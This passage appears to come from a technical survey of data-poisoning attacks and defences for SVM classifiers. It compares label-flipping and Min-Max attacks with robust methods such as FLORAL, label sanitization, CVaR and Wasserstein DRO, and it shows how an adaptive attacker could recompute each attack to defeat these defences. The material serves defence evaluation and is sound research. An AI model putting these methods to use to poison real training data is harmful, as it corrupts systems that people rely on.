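The amount of contamination also differs too much between studies for a direct comparison. Alfa flipped 5 to 25% of the labels in the FLORAL tests, while the attacker in Sever's Enron tests added 1 to 3% poisoned points. The Enron attacker had far fewer points but could choose their features, so Sever's lower error on Enron doesn't show that it is a better defence than FLORAL.

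Results on small two-dimensional datasets may not carry over to larger problems. On Moon, 500 points cover the two crescents densely, so a point's 20 nearest neighbours are usually good evidence about its label. This is less likely with hundreds of features. Label sanitization did best under Alfa at 5% and 10% on Moon, but it was by far the worst of the SVM-based methods in two tests on larger problems. On the IMDB data, which have 768 features, its error was 29.4% with 40% of the labels flipped, twice that of the ordinary SVM. On the MNIST digits, its error was 47.4% under alfa-tilt at 25%, compared with 28.7% for the ordinary SVM.

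All the FLORAL comparisons use RBF kernels. A defence that repairs isolated flipped regions might affect a linear SVM differently, because a linear boundary can only move as a whole.

### Recomputing Alfa for a robust learner

Xiao and colleagues write Alfa's objective for a general loss, and the hinge loss is only one choice. An attacker can therefore replace the ordinary learner with a robust one. With a robust loss R, the coefficient that decides which labels to flip becomes

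kᵢ = [R(−mᵢ) − R(mᵢ)] − [R(−aᵢ) − R(aᵢ)],

where aᵢ and mᵢ are again the point's margins under the clean and the new classifier. Both classifiers now come from robust training, and the rest of the search stays the same.

The ramp loss R is a hinge loss capped at 2. Flipping the label of a point with margin m changes its loss by R(−m) − R(m), which is 2m for margins between −1 and 1 and stays at −2 or 2 outside that range. Alfa's first pass treats the new losses as zero, so every point with a clean margin above 1 has the same coefficient, −2. Under the ordinary hinge loss, a point with a margin of 6 would have a coefficient of −7 and rank well ahead of a point with a margin of 1. With the ramp loss, Alfa no longer ranks the furthest points first as it usually does, so the attacker needs another way to choose the first flips, such as trying several random sets.

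On later passes, the lowest possible coefficient is −4, which belongs to points whose margin was at least 1 under the clean classifier and is −1 or less under the new one. The search therefore favours labels that the robust learner has fully reversed. If flips that target ordinary training leave the robust learner unchanged, this search can look for a different set of flips that the robust learner will fit.

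Training with a ramp loss can end at different local solutions, so the attacker should use the defender's own algorithm and starting point. The objective may then rise from one pass to the next, unlike in ordinary Alfa. The attacker can therefore measure the error on the original labels after every pass and keep the most harmful set of label flips.

The 2012 test of LN-SVM used an attack adapted to the defence. An attacker could adapt to FLORAL in the same way, by running its full training in place of the ordinary SVM. Because FLORAL flips labels at random during training, the attacker would average the results of several runs. Alfa usually converged within 5 to 10 passes against ordinary SVMs, so one search on Moon might take only 5 to 10 FLORAL trainings, or a few times that with averaging. For label sanitization, the attacker would apply the relabelling step before each retraining, so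 the search would favour flips that remain after relabelling.

### Recomputing Min-Max for a robust objective

The Min-Max attack adds the points with the highest loss, so whether it still works depends on how the robust objective treats those points.

The attack carries over well to CVaR, the average loss over the worst-fitting share of points. Raising a point's loss never lowers CVaR, so the worst position for a new point is still the permitted position with the highest loss. CVaR is also convex in the weights, so gradient steps approach the best response. The attacker only has to drop points outside the worst-fitting share from the gradient step. The guarantee that connects the attack to its upper bound still holds, because the CVaR of a mixture of datasets is at least the average of their separate CVaRs.

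Wasserstein DRO with fixed labels needs even less change, because it adds the penalty δ‖w‖ to the average loss. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proposes it as a defence. DRO is usually used to protect against changes in the data after training, but it can also protect against changes before training. Because distance is symmetric, if the poisoned data lie within δ of the clean data, the clean data also lie within δ of the poisoned data. The worst-case loss that the learner minimises is then an upper bound on its loss on the clean data.

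This guarantee may be too loose to help. If 2.9% of the points have moved a distance of 10, δ must be at least 0.29, and the learner minimises the average loss plus 0.29‖w‖. This strengthens the weight penalty, and Koh and colleagues found that a stronger penalty generally raised the error on Enron with a distance filter in place. They computed the poison for a different λ, so an attack recomputed for the new penalty could do even more harm.

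A capped loss changes the attack much more, because basic Min-Max would select points at the cap, which would have no influence on the learner. The attacker has to find points with losses below the cap that still shift the classifier in a harmful direction. Improved Min-Max already favors such points, because its decoy constraint permits only points that fit the decoy well.

There is also a limit on what any such attack could do to an ideal learner. Cap the hinge loss at 1, so that every misclassified point has a loss of exactly 1. If the learner kept the clean classifier, the poison could add at most ε to its combined loss. Leaving out the weight penalty, a learner that found the best solution would therefore satisfy

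error on the clean training points ≤ capped loss of the clean classifier + ε.

If the clean classifier's capped loss is 0.06 and ε = 0.03, added points cannot push that error above 9%. For the ordinary hinge loss, the last term is ε times the highest loss of any permitted point, so a highest loss of 20 would raise the limit to 66%.

But a real learner may not find the best solution, as the 20-point example showed, so an adaptive attacker would target the search for it. The attacker would run the defender's algorithm from its usual starting point with each candidate set of poison and keep the set that led to the worst local solution. A defender could respond by trying several starting points and keeping the solution with the lowest capped loss. Reporting results for both one start and many would show whether an attack exploited a weakness in the objective or only in the algorithm that minimises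 it.
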